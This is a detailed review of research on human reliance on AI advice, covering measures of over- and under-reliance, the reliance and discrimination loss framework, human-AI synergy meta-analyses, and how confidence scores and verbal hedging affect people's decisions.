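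When those radiologists disagreed with the AI, their score for self-anchoring bias, which compares rejecting right advice with accepting it, was 6.94, and their score for automation bias was 0.02. In terms of RAIR and RSR, they accepted right advice that contradicted them only about one time in seven, and wrong advice about one time in fifty. They could evidently tell right advice from wrong to some extent, but they switched so rarely that the AI made little difference to their accuracy. Campagner and colleagues describe this as a substantial bias. It was not obviously unreasonable, though, because the radiologists alone were right 79% of the time and the AI 80%, so there was little reason to trust either over the other.

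### When errors differ in cost

Every score built from the eight outcomes treats all wrong answers as equally bad. Suppose again that a missed tumour does 100 units of harm and a needless follow-up does 5. Group B gave up a right answer five times. If people followed the AI's advice to dismiss a tumour all five times, the harm is 500 units, but if they followed its advice to report a clear scan each time, the harm is 25. In both cases, RSR is 0.75 and final accuracy is 81%.

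In a hospital, the group with better scores can do more harm if its errors are more serious. Suppose group B's 5 wrong switches and 13 rejections of right advice all led to missed tumours, while group A's 32 errors of these two kinds all led to needless follow-ups. Group B's errors would do 1,800 units of harm and group A's only 160, not counting the 20 mistakes that both groups shared with the AI.

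Guo and colleagues account for these consequences by scoring expected payoffs. They separate the loss from relying on the AI too often or too rarely from the loss caused by failing to distinguish when to follow it. Their method requires a payoff for every outcome, and hospitals and patients may disagree about how bad a missed tumour is compared with a needless biopsy. Researchers can avoid that question by reporting RAIR and RSR separately for missed tumours and false alarms, but if the AI's errors were split evenly between the two, a participant who made 20 decisions would have only about one case for each RSR.

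## Can someone rely the right amount and still follow the wrong advice?

In many experiments, people with AI advice do worse than the AI does alone. That suggests they relied on it too little, since they could have done as well as the AI by always following its advice. Yet when researchers sort the mistakes by the common standard, most are cases of accepting wrong advice, which suggests people relied on it too much. Guo and colleagues built their framework to resolve this contradiction.

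Group A from the 200-decision example fits both descriptions. It was right 74% of the time, compared with 80% for the AI, and 32 of its 52 mistakes came from accepting wrong advice. But someone who always followed the AI would have made 40 mistakes, all by accepting wrong advice, so sorting mistakes by type can't show whether a group should have followed the AI more often. Group B switched as often as group A but was right 81% of the time, because it chose better when to switch.

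### How often do people and AI beat the better of the two?

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) collected 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. These gave 370 comparisons. The experiments measured performance in different ways, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

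People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations on average, but worse than whichever of people or AI was better alone, by 0.23. So complementary performance, which Vaccaro and colleagues call synergy, was not the usual result. Results varied widely between experiments. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

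They illustrate the difference with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, which used the same design and an equally accurate AI for several tasks. Some participants also saw the AI's accuracy on the type of case they were judging.

| | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. The room for improvement doesn't seem to explain the difference between the two tasks. If the errors were independent, someone who always knew whom to believe would be right on 88% of the reviews and 95% of the birds, about 15 and 14 points above the more accurate of the two, person or AI. A simpler explanation for part of the pattern is that people who mostly keep their own answers lose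 little accuracy when they are the better judge and a lot when the AI is. That could account for the loss on the reviews, but it can't explain the 9-point gain on the birds.

In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published an update in *AutoAnalysis* that covers only generative AI, such as language models. Its studies hardly overlap with the earlier ones, but the pattern is the same.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 update |
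|---|---|---|
| Kind of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 (370 comparisons) | +0.53 (1,955 comparisons) |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 (370 comparisons) | −0.35 (171 comparisons) |

The second row of results rests on much less evidence in the update, because fewer than one comparison in ten included the AI working alone. Of the 54 experiments that included it, the researchers left out 8 unusual ones as a check, and the estimate shrank from −0.35 to −0.20. AI agents also carried out the review, from the search to the extraction of the numbers. The authors checked only 30 papers at each of three stages, and an auditing agent from another model family agreed with 83% of the decisions about which papers to include. The size of the shortfall is therefore uncertain, but two largely separate sets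 of studies both found one.

The typical experiment may also have given people little chance to do well. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical study ran one session of about 30 decisions, with no practice or feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers had conditions with feedback. In those conditions, the human and AI together scored slightly above whichever of them did better alone (*g* = 0.12). In conditions without it, they scored below (*g* = −0.17).

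Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and no study had varied feedback alone, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. In three studies with data on each decision, Berger and colleagues also found that participants learned to side with a better AI over time only when they had informative signals.

Comparing the team's performance with that of whichever does better alone, the person or the AI, shows whether people gained anything from combining their judgement with the AI's. It doesn't show how much they could have gained, or whether they did worse than they could have because they followed the AI too often, too rarely or in the wrong cases.

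### Separating how often from when

Guo and colleagues treat the final decision as a choice between two recommendations, the person's own initial answer and the AI's. The reliance level is the switch fraction expressed as a probability, which is 0.60 (42 of 70) for both group A and group B. The framework compares a group's actual score with three scores an ideal decision-maker could achieve. In the example, each right answer earns one point, so the score equals accuracy.

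The rational baseline is the score the ideal decision-maker would get if she knew each party's overall accuracy but had to follow the same party every time. In the example, she would always follow the AI, so the baseline is 80%.

For the rational benchmark, she also sees each case and both answers. She knows how likely each answer is to be right given what she sees, and she picks the better one. To work this out for the example, we need to know what people can see. Suppose that some cases are visibly clear and others unclear, and that the 70 disagreements divide up like this:

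| | AI right | Person right | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 clear cases | 39 | 1 | Follow the AI |
| 30 unclear cases | 11 | 19 | Keep one's own answer |

The ideal decision-maker follows the AI on clear cases and keeps her own answer on unclear ones, so she gets 39 + 19 = 58 disagreements right. Adding the 110 cases where both parties were right from the start gives 168 out of 200, or 84%. She follows the AI in 40 of the 70 disagreements, so the optimal reliance level is 40/70, or 0.57. The gap between benchmark and baseline, 4 percentage points here, is the most anyone could gain from having both recommendations instead of only the better one.

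The remaining score is the best anyone could achieve at the group's own reliance level. To calculate it, Guo and colleagues rank the disagreements by how much better the AI's answer is expected to be, then follow the AI from the top of the list until they reach that level. Groups A and B followed the AI 42 times. The best way to do that is to follow it on all 40 clear cases and 2 unclear ones. The two extra switches reduce the number of right answers by about 0.5 on average, which brings the score to 83.7%.

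The total shortfall can now be divided into two losses:

reliance loss = (benchmark − best score at own reliance level) / (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (best score at own reliance level − actual score) / (benchmark − baseline)

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases.

| | Group A | Group B |
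|---|---|---|
| Reliance level (optimal: 0.57) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Actual score | 74% | 81% |
| Best score at that reliance level | 83.7% | 83.7% |
| Reliance loss | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Discrimination loss | 2.43 | 0.68 |
| Total loss | 2.50 | 0.75 |

Both groups rely on the AI slightly more than is optimal, but this barely lowers their performance. Group A loses nearly 10 percentage points by following the AI in the wrong cases. Its total loss is above 1, which means that it did worse than the baseline and would have done better by always following the AI. Group B achieved complementary performance but gained only 1 of the 4 available points.

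So someone can rely on an AI about the right amount and still follow the wrong advice. Group A's switches were no better than random, but a researcher who saw only how much the group relied on the AI might conclude that nothing needed fixing.

Guo and colleagues measure reliance loss by its effect on the score, not by the distance between two reliance levels, because the same distance can change the score a lot or not at all. If neither the person nor the AI knew anything about the answer, every reliance level would score equally badly, so it would make no sense to call one of them an error.

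The optimal level of reliance is optimal only for someone who can tell the cases apart. If training lowered group A's reliance from 0.60 to the optimal 0.57 but the group went on choosing at random, its accuracy would fall from 74% to about 73.6%. Raising its reliance to 1 would increase its accuracy to 80%. Guo and colleagues accept that a change meant to reduce one loss will probably affect the other. In this example, teaching the group to recognize unclear cases could add up to 10 points, but if it can't learn to do so, it should follow the AI every time.

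### Three experiments re-analysed

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to data from three published experiments. In the first, a 2019 study by Lai and Tan, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive, with different amounts of help from an AI. Lai and Tan had found that people did better, and accepted the AI's predictions more often, when it gave them more information.

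On re-analysis, the baseline was higher than almost every score participants achieved. The benchmark was only slightly higher than the baseline, because participants' own judgements added little to the AI's. Even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from having both, so the experiment was a poor test of whether people and AI can complement each other. Failing to beat the AI in such a study is weak evidence of how well people judge advice.

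A small gap between benchmark and baseline also makes the two losses hard to interpret, because both are divided by that gap. If the gap in the 200-decision example were half a point instead of 4 points, with a benchmark of 80.5%, group A's total loss would rise from 2.5 to 13, even though the group was still right 74% of the time. Reporting the losses in percentage points as well helps.

Lai and Tan's participants had similar reliance losses whether they saw a heatmap of influential words or the AI's overall accuracy, but those who saw the accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues think people learned something from the accuracy figure about how the AI's predictions relate to the truth. That is possible, but the figure is the same for every review, so people couldn't use it alone to tell which ones the AI misjudged. They would have to combine it with something else,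 such as how sure they were of their own answer.

The second experiment, published in 2021 by Bansal and colleagues, used an AI about as accurate as people, which avoided the problem of an overwhelmingly better AI. Participants judged the sentiment of texts or answered law school admission questions, with or without explanations of the AI's answers. Guo and colleagues re-analysed the law questions. In every condition, people with AI did better than either the AI or people alone, but they achieved only a small part of the possible improvement.

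The re-analysis found that participants relied on the AI more than was optimal in all conditions. This partly supports Bansal and colleagues, who had suspected that explanations brought no further improvement because they led people to over-rely on the AI. But the excess reliance accounted for very little of the participants' loss. Most of the loss came from accepting the AI's answers to the wrong questions, as it did for group A. Participants therefore needed help recognizing the questions on which the AI was likely to fail, and lowering their trust in it on every question would have been the wrong remedy.

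In the third experiment, also from 2021, Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested, giving both a probability and a yes-or-no answer. Some participants saw the AI's assessment with the question, and others made their own prediction before seeing it. Fogliato and colleagues wanted to know whether seeing the assessment immediately would anchor people's predictions, pulling them towards it. They found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups.

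Guo and colleagues report that people who answered first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. If so, answering first helped people follow the AI at a better rate but did not help them choose the right cases, and the groups behaved differently despite similar accuracy. This result is uncertain because, in an appendix that repeats the analysis with a different estimate of the benchmark, they report that reliance loss was better in the group that saw the AI's assessment at once. The appendix is supposed to confirm the main analysis, so this may be a wording error, but as printed the two statements contradict each other.

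They also conclude from the same data that people were better at giving probabilities than yes-or-no answers. Some of this difference comes from the scoring rule, which takes the gap between the answer and the outcome, squares it and subtracts the result from 1. Someone who knows nothing scores 0.75 every time by answering 50%, but only 0.50 on average by guessing yes or no at random.

### What accuracy can a given rate of agreement produce?

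The framework needs an initial answer for every decision. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, ask what we can learn from a one-step design, where researchers have only the agreement fraction, the AI's accuracy and the accuracy of the final decisions. They show that for questions with two possible answers, each agreement fraction allows only a certain range of accuracy. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, the ranges look like this:

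| Agreement fraction | Lowest possible accuracy | Expected accuracy if people can't tell right advice from wrong | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| 60% | 40% | 56% | 80% |
| 80% | 60% | 68% | 100% |
| 86% | 66% | 71.6% | 94% |
| 100% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Suppose someone accepts 60 of an AI's 100 recommendations and overrides the other 40. If the AI is wrong only 20 times, at least 20 of her overrides must be mistakes. Even if she catches every error, she gets 80 right answers, the same as the AI. If she accepts fewer recommendations, she still can't beat it. In general, people can do better than the AI alone only if the percentage of recommendations they accept is above twice the AI's accuracy, minus 100%. For an AI that is right 90% of the time, this threshold is 80%.

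Agreeing with the AI too rarely can therefore make complementary performance impossible, while agreeing too often only limits how large the gain can be. Someone who agrees with this AI 95% of the time could still beat it by 5 percentage points if all her overrides were correct. As AI systems become more accurate, it takes fewer overrides to rule out complementary performance, and a radiologist who doesn't know how accurate her software has become may pass that limit without realizing it.

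Because the ranges are wide, very different behaviour can produce the same accuracy. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine an AI that is right 70% of the time and people who agree with half of its recommendations and are right half the time. With one kind of explanation, people agree with only 30% of the recommendations, all of them right, and their accuracy rises to 60%. With another, they agree with 90%, and their accuracy also rises to 60%, but only because they override less often, and every override they still make is a mistake. Judged by accuracy alone, the two explanations would look equally good.

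People can beat the AI by luck. If the AI is right on 7 of 10 cases and a participant accepts 7 of its recommendations at random, she has an 18% chance of being more accurate than the AI. If the AI is right on 60 of 100 cases and she overrides it on 5 at random, the chance is still about 31%. This chance falls quickly when researchers combine the decisions of many participants, so luck is mainly a reason to distrust claims about individuals or very small samples.

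Schoeffer and colleagues separate the quality of agreement from its rate by calculating where the final accuracy falls within the range that rate allows, scoring the bottom of the range as 0 and the top as 1. Groups A and B both agree with the AI in 86% of cases, so their accuracy could be anywhere from 66% to 94%. Group A's accuracy is 74%, which gives a quality of 0.29, and group B's is 81%, which gives 0.54.

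Quality of reliance looks similar to discrimination, but it also reflects skill at the task. Someone from either group who never looked at the AI's advice would match it in 65% of cases by coincidence and be right in 65%. At that rate of agreement, accuracy could range from 45% to 85%, so their quality of reliance would be 0.50, much better than group A's.

The quality score that people would get by chance depends on the AI's accuracy, though Schoeffer and colleagues suggest using the score to compare studies on the grounds that it is independent of accuracy. They calculate scores of 0.22 and 0.29 for an experiment by Liu and colleagues, where the AI was right about 67% of the time, and 0.50 to 0.53 for one of their own, where it was right 57% of the time. By their formula, people who accepted advice at random, at about the rates seen in these studies, would score roughly 0.33 in the first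 experiment and 0.43 in the second. Some of the gap between the studies therefore comes from the difference in the AIs' accuracy. Participants in the first experiment still did slightly worse than chance, accepting wrong recommendations a little more often than right ones.

They also re-analysed a 2022 experiment by Tejeda and colleagues, in which people classified everyday images. Some answered before seeing the AI's advice, and others saw it immediately. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, which brought their rate of agreement closer to the AI's accuracy of 59%, but their final decisions were less accurate. The result was similar in the main analysis of the re-arrest experiment, where answering first brought people closer to following the AI the right amount but didn't make them better at choosing which advice to follow.

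Schoeffer and colleagues treat an agreement fraction equal to the AI's accuracy as optimal, because a perfect score is possible only at that fraction. Guo and colleagues' optimal reliance level is a different standard. In the 200-decision example, the ideal decision-maker agrees with the AI in 170 cases, or 85%, because she can't detect the 20 mistakes she shares with it and accepts some wrong advice on clear cases. The AI is right 80% of the time, so she over-relies on it by Schoeffer and colleagues' definition, although nobody with the same information could do better.

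### Which signals should the benchmark include?

The verdict on groups A and B depends heavily on the assumption that people can see whether a case is clear. If they can't, they know only that the AI is right in 50 out of 70 disagreements. Always following it would then be optimal, and the benchmark would equal the baseline of 80%. If instead every case had some detail that showed who is right, the benchmark would be 90%, since at least one of the person and the AI is right in 180 of the 200 cases. The next table gives the losses in percentage points because the usual formulas would divide by zero in the first row.

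| What an ideal decision-maker could tell | Benchmark | Optimal reliance level | Best score at 0.60 | Reliance loss, both groups | Discrimination loss, group A | Discrimination loss, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the overall accuracies | 80% | 1.00 | 74% | 6 | 0 | −7 |
| Whether the case is clear | 84% | 0.57 | 83.7% | 0.3 | 9.7 | 2.7 |
| Who is right in every case | 90% | 0.71 | 86% | 4 | 12 | 5 |

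Each group behaves the same way in all three rows, but both rely more than is optimal in the middle row and less than is optimal in the other two. In the first row, group A has no discrimination loss, and its whole shortfall comes from overriding a better adviser. Group B's loss is negative, which means it did better than the framework's maximum for its reliance level, so it must have used a signal that is missing from the benchmark.

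With real data, researchers often can't tell which row they are in. If cases were simple and repeated often, they could count how often the AI was right on each kind. But a hotel review or a defendant's history may be unlike any other in the data. If researchers treat each unique case as its own kind, they get something like the last row. The AI was right on the only case of that kind, so it appears certain to have been right. This method overfits, meaning it treats chance features of one data set as a general pattern, and the resulting benchmark is too high.

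Guo and colleagues therefore use it as an upper bound. For a lower bound, they group similar cases, calculate the best choice for each group, and check the result on data they had set aside. Fewer, broader groups make the estimate more stable but discard details that an ideal decision-maker could use. Their main results use the upper bound, and they report that the lower bound supports the same conclusions. The conclusion about Lai and Tan's experiment seems especially secure, because even a generous estimate of the possible gain was small. The size of a discrimination loss is less certain, because an inflated benchmark can inflate it too.

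Even a perfectly estimated benchmark may be too high for people to reach. The ideal decision-maker knows that the AI is right in 39 of 40 disagreements on clear cases and only 11 of 30 on unclear ones. A participant can see that a case is unclear without knowing that the AI's answer is then less likely to be right than her own. If nobody tells her, she has to learn it from feedback, and in a session of 20 decisions she would meet only about 4 clear disagreements and 3 unclear ones. Berger and colleagues cite an argument by Hullman, Kale and Hartline that some experiments don't give even an ideal decision-maker enough information to identify the right answer, so researchers who conclude from them that people are biased are too pessimistic. A large discrimination loss shows that someone who understood the signals could have made better decisions, not that the participants were careless.

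People may also have information that researchers never recorded. A radiologist who has spoken to the patient may know something that isn't in the scan or the data. A benchmark calculated without that information would be too low, and she might appear to rely too little on her software when she has good reasons to override it.

The framework also treats every final decision as a choice between two answers. That suits a yes-or-no diagnosis but not a numerical forecast, where people can move partway toward the AI's number. Guo and colleagues leave such cases to future work. They also point out that discrimination loss can come from misjudging either the AI's chance of being right or one's own. The same loss of 2.43 could have either cause, and people would need different help depending on which it was.

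## Does showing the AI's confidence help people decide when to override it?

Many AI models produce a confidence score for each answer, which should help people judge the AI's chance of being right. If the radiologist's software marks one spot as a tumour with 95% confidence and another with 60%, she could give more weight to the first reading.

### Calibrated confidence and calibrated trust

An AI's stated confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the AI is right. Of the answers it gives at 80%, 80% are right, and of those it gives at 60%, 60% are right. A common measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps:

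expected calibration error = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose the software gives 50 readings at 90% confidence and gets 40 right (80%), and gives another 50 at 70% confidence and gets 35 right (70%). Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05, or 5 percentage points.

Calibrated confidence is a property of the AI's scores alone. Calibrated trust also involves a person's attitude, so either can exist without the other. A radiologist who distrusts all software may ignore perfectly calibrated scores. Another may have learned that her software is right only 80% of the time when it reports 95% confidence, so her trust is calibrated even though the software's confidence is not.

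Calibrated confidence scores can also be useless for deciding when to override. In the next example, the software reads 200 scans and gets 160 right, while the radiologist alone would get 130 right. The software's confidence is perfectly calibrated in every row.

| Software's confidence | Radiologist's own accuracy | Best use of the score | Correct reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on all 200 scans | 65% | Always follow the software | 160 |
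| 95% on 100 scans, 65% on the other 100 | 80% on the first 100, 50% on the others | Always follow the software | 160 |
| 95% on 100 scans, 65% on the other 100 | 55% on the first 100, 75% on the others | Override the software when its score is 65% | 170 |

In the first row the confidence score never changes, so she learns nothing from it about any particular scan. In the second row the score separates easy scans from hard ones, but the hard ones are hard for her too, and she would make more errors by overriding the AI. The third row is the only one where a low score marks the scans that she judges better than the AI does.

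### The first test of confidence scores

Later studies of confidence scores often build on an experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*. Its 72 participants predicted whether people in 1994 census data earned more than $50,000 a year. For each person, they saw eight characteristics and the share of people with each characteristic who earned that much. After 20 practice cases with feedback, each participant judged 40 more, gaining 5 cents for a right answer and losing 2 cents for a wrong one.

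Participants made their own prediction first and then chose between it and the model's. Half of them saw the model's confidence, expressed as the number of times out of 10 that it was right about similar people. The researchers also varied whether participants saw the model's prediction before deciding whether to use it. They drew equal numbers of cases from five bands of confidence between 50% and 100%, so that the model was unsure about many of them.

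Without confidence scores, people switched to the model at about the same rate whatever its confidence. With the scores, they switched much more often when its confidence was above 80%, even when they could not see its prediction. Zhang and colleagues call this better trust calibration, but they measured switching, so they strictly found that people's reliance followed the model's confidence.

Showing the confidence scores did not make the final decisions significantly more accurate. People alone were right 65% of the time and the model 75%, and people were less accurate than the model at every confidence level, including the lowest. The experiment therefore resembled the second row of the table, and nobody could have been more accurate than the model by using its score alone to decide when to override it. The scores made people more willing to follow the model when its confidence was high,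 but they seldom disagreed with it in those cases, so few answers changed.

Some participants knew the marital status of the person in each case, which their model did not. This gave them only a small advantage, because leaving it out reduced the model's accuracy only from 84% to 83%. Zhang and colleagues expect confidence scores to help more where people and the AI have different knowledge. The experiment could also have missed a small improvement, because only 36 people saw the scores and 36 did not.

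In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) also found no significant gain in accuracy when they showed a model's confidence to some of 94 people doing the same kind of task. People who saw the scores accepted wrong advice less often but rejected correct advice more often, so they seem to have become warier of the advice as a whole. In the earlier experiment, the scores had made people switch more often overall. Showing confidence can evidently raise or lower people's reliance on the AI without improving their decisions.

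### When the score points the wrong way

Zhang and colleagues used a well-calibrated model. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when confidence is misleading. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered, saw a simulated AI's answer labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could then revise their own. The AI was right on 10 of the 20 puzzles. People in a pilot study had solved about 26% without help.

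On eight puzzles, the confidence label matched whether the AI's answer was correct: the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. On seven, the label was misleading because the AI was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. The other five puzzles had medium-confidence labels.

| | Label matched the answer | Label was misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy after seeing the advice | 20 points | 2 points |
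| Appropriate reliance | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Automation bias (odds of accepting wrong advice, relative to resisting it) | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Conservatism bias (odds of rejecting right advice, relative to accepting it) | 0.54 | 6.29 |
| Perceived usefulness (1 to 4) | 2.21 | 2.09 |

The conservatism scores differ most. When correct advice was labeled low-confidence, people who had started with a wrong answer usually kept it, even though they were bad at the puzzles and the AI was their best chance of solving them.

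Fregosi and colleagues call the two kinds of label calibrated and miscalibrated, but they use the words differently from the definition above. An AI that is right on 90 of 100 answers given at 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated in the usual sense. By their definition, its 10 errors are miscalibrated because the AI was confident and wrong. The experiment therefore measures the damage done by individual misleading scores, which even a well-calibrated AI produces when it makes mistakes at high confidence. Every participant used the same AI, so the experiment does not compare a well-calibrated system with a badly calibrated one.

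Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants may have sensed when the confidence label did not match the answer, because they relied less on misleading advice and rated it slightly less useful. A simpler explanation is that people judged the advice by its label. The automation bias scores for high and low confidence are also 0.46 and 0.14, because wrong advice was misleading exactly when it was labeled high confidence, so both comparisons use the same cases. Usefulness ratings depended much more on the label (2.48 for high confidence, 1.87 for low) than on whether it matched the answer.

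If so, people followed the labels even though they were almost worthless, since they matched the answer on eight puzzles and misled on seven. The exact size of the effect is uncertain, because each puzzle always came with the same advice and label, and some puzzles may have been easier than others. No group saw the advice without a confidence label, so the experiment can't show whether people would have done better without labels.

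Fregosi and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou in which making an AI seem more confident than it was sometimes improved people's accuracy. This could happen if people would otherwise give good advice too little weight. But an inflated confidence score makes wrong advice more persuasive too, and a hospital that inflated its software's scores would mislead its own radiologists.

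### How sure people are of themselves

To use a confidence score, a person has to compare it with her own chance of being right. Suppose the software is 70% sure that a scan is clear and the radiologist is 90% sure that it shows a tumour. If both figures are calibrated and a missed tumour is no worse than a false alarm, she should override the software. But if she is right only 60% of the time when she feels 90% sure, she should follow the software.

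People do act on their own confidence. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, an experiment published in 2026, each extra point of confidence in a person's first answer reduced the odds of adopting conflicting advice by about 42%. For someone with a 50% chance of switching, one more point of confidence would lower that chance to about 37%, and two more points would lower it to about 25%.

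Ma and colleagues tried to make people's self-confidence more accurate. In a study without AI, 241 people predicted incomes, and the researchers compared three methods with no help. One group had to think of reasons why their answers might be wrong, another bet coins on their answers, and a third first practised on 20 cases with feedback on whether they were right and how well their confidence matched their accuracy. All three groups were more accurate than the group without help. Giving reasons and getting feedback also reduced the calibration error in people's confidence, but betting did not. The group without help had the least accurate confidence, yet rated its confidence as more appropriate than the groups that gave reasons or got feedback rated theirs.

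The researchers then tested the feedback method with an AI that was right 75% of the time and always displayed its confidence. Of 117 participants, 57 received the feedback session. When these participants disagreed with the AI, they were more likely than the others to follow whichever of them was more confident, the participant or the AI. They rejected correct advice less often, and their final decisions were more accurate than the AI's and those of participants without feedback.

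It is less clear that these participants became better at judging advice. They had practised on 20 cases with the right answers provided, and they were already right 78% of the time before seeing the AI's prediction. Ma and colleagues' measure of under-reliance also falls when people start with more right answers. Neither accuracy in cases of initial disagreement nor over-reliance improved significantly.

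People who had received the feedback made fewer errors when the AI's confidence matched whether it was right, but more errors when the AI was confident and wrong or unsure and right. Someone who sensibly follows the more confident party, themselves or the AI, will be misled whenever that party is wrong. Ma and colleagues argue that the benefit outweighs the harm if the AI is well calibrated, because only a minority of its confidence scores are then misleading.

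He et al. studied people's confidence in a whole set of answers rather than in a single answer. Participants answered logic questions with an AI's help and, after each batch of six, estimated how many they had got right. The AI was right on four of the six questions in each batch.

| First six questions | Underrated themselves | Judged themselves accurately | Overrated themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
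| Final accuracy | 72% | 61% | 45% |
| Switch fraction | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| RAIR | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| RSR | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.27 |

People who overrated themselves switched to the AI's answer less often and failed to follow correct advice much more often. He and colleagues take this as evidence that an inflated view of one's own skill causes under-reliance. That is plausible, but the way they formed the groups would produce some of this pattern even without such an effect. If everyone guesses that they got four out of six right, a participant who rejects good advice and gets three right will count as overrating herself, while one who follows it and gets five right will count as underrating herself, even though both have the same opinion of their ability.

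He and colleagues measured self-assessment but did not manipulate it directly. Instead, they varied whether people received a four-question tutorial that gave the right answers and explained their mistakes. Among the 87 people who had misjudged themselves and then took the tutorial, the average error in their estimates fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14, but their reliance did not improve overall. For those who had overrated themselves, RAIR improved from 0.24 to 0.36, though this was not significant under the researchers' strict threshold. For those who had underrated themselves, RAIR fell from 0.68 to 0.45, RSR from 0.72 to 0.30 and accuracy from 73% to 55%.

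He and colleagues suspect that the tutorial gave this last group an exaggerated sense of being better than the AI. Luck probably explains part of the change. Many of the people who did better than they expected on the first six questions will have been lucky, and they would tend to do worse on the next six even without a tutorial. For the same reason, people who did worse than they expected would tend to improve. A comparison with similar people who had no tutorial would separate its effect from luck, but the figures here are only for each group before and after the tutorial.

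### Confidence in words

A language model can express confidence with everyday phrases such as "I'm certain it's" or "I think it might be". People are used to these phrases but don't always interpret them the same way. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, a 2025 paper on how models express doubt, describes experiments in which people took the same phrase to mean a higher probability when the event was common or its consequences were severe. A patient might therefore take "possibly" to mean a higher probability when it describes cancer than when it describes an equally common but harmless condition.

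An AI's expressions of confidence may also be only weakly related to whether its answers are right. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) asked three models about 7,500 multiple-choice questions in each of five languages and had them include an expression of confidence with each answer. The best of the three was GPT-4o, a 2024 model that newer ones have since overtaken. About 85% of its strongly worded answers, such as those with "I'm certain", were right (from 82% in Mandarin to 89% in English), compared with about 78% of all its answers. For the two Llama models, strongly worded answers were no more accurate than the rest.

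Rathi and colleagues tested bilingual speakers on difficult geography questions. Participants saw only the opening of a reply, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the model or look up the answer themselves. They relied too much on confidently worded replies in every language. GPT-4o hedged far more often in Japanese than in English, but participants were also more willing to rely on a hedged reply in Japanese. These two differences cancelled out, so the risk of over-reliance was no lower in Japanese than in English.

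The method came from *REL-A.I.*, whose published version reports nine studies with 450 participants. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2025) state in the abstract that polite openings such as "I'm happy to help!" made people see a model as more competent and rely on it 30% more. Such openings don't indicate whether the answer is right.

In a 2024 version of the paper by Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, the greetings themselves had a smaller effect than 30%. Adding them to half of an agent's replies raised reliance by 1.68% on average, and "I'm happy to help!" raised it by 2.87%. The 30% difference was between users who saw the greeting agent as more competent and users who saw it as less competent. Participants rated competence after the game, so some may have rated the agent higher because they had relied on it more. The evidence that greetings raise reliance is stronger than the evidence for a 30%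 effect, though the published version includes more studies and may support that figure better.

The 2024 version also found that people relied less on a moderately confident phrase when it came from an agent that usually sounded certain than when it came from one that usually sounded unsure. People seem to judge a phrase against the agent's usual manner. So even if a company matched each phrase to the right probability on average, users could take "I believe it's" as a warning from a chatbot that usually sounds confident and as reassurance from one that usually sounds hesitant.

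More hedging does not solve the problem either. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, a 2026 paper, cites a finding that hedging made people less confident and less likely to accept answers, but no more accurate. Beginning every chatbot reply with "I might be wrong, but" does not help the user tell which replies to doubt.

### Using a score to decide what to check

Together, these experiments suggest that a confidence display can show people when the AI is unsure, which they can't otherwise tell. It works best if the scores are calibrated on the cases people will actually see and if people do better than the AI on cases where its confidence is low. A display doesn't make people better at the task, show them how reliable their own judgement is, or reveal when a high-confidence answer is wrong.

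Even when overriding would not help, people can use the confidence score to choose which answers to check. In the second row of the first table, for example, the radiologist is worse than the software on both kinds of scan. Suppose an error costs 100, and a second reading that always catches errors costs 15. Without scores, each of the software's readings has a 20% chance of being wrong, so accepting one costs 20 on average and she should check them all for 15 each. With scores, she should check only the 100 scans at 65% confidence. The others have a 5% chance of being wrong, so accepting them costs 5 each on average. This lowers her average cost per scan to 10.

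This saves a third of the cost, but five wrong readings out of the 200 now go into signed reports, and the software gave each of them 95% confidence. To catch any of them, the radiologist would need a reason to doubt the software that is unrelated to its confidence score.

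## Do explanations or enforced reflection help people reject wrong advice?

An explanation might give the radiologist a reason to doubt her software when it is confident and wrong. Suppose the software diagnoses lung cancer and highlights the part of the scan that most influenced the diagnosis. If the highlight falls on an artefact outside the lung, she can see that something has gone wrong. Many researchers hoped that explanations would generally help in this way, by exposing the faulty reasoning behind wrong answers.

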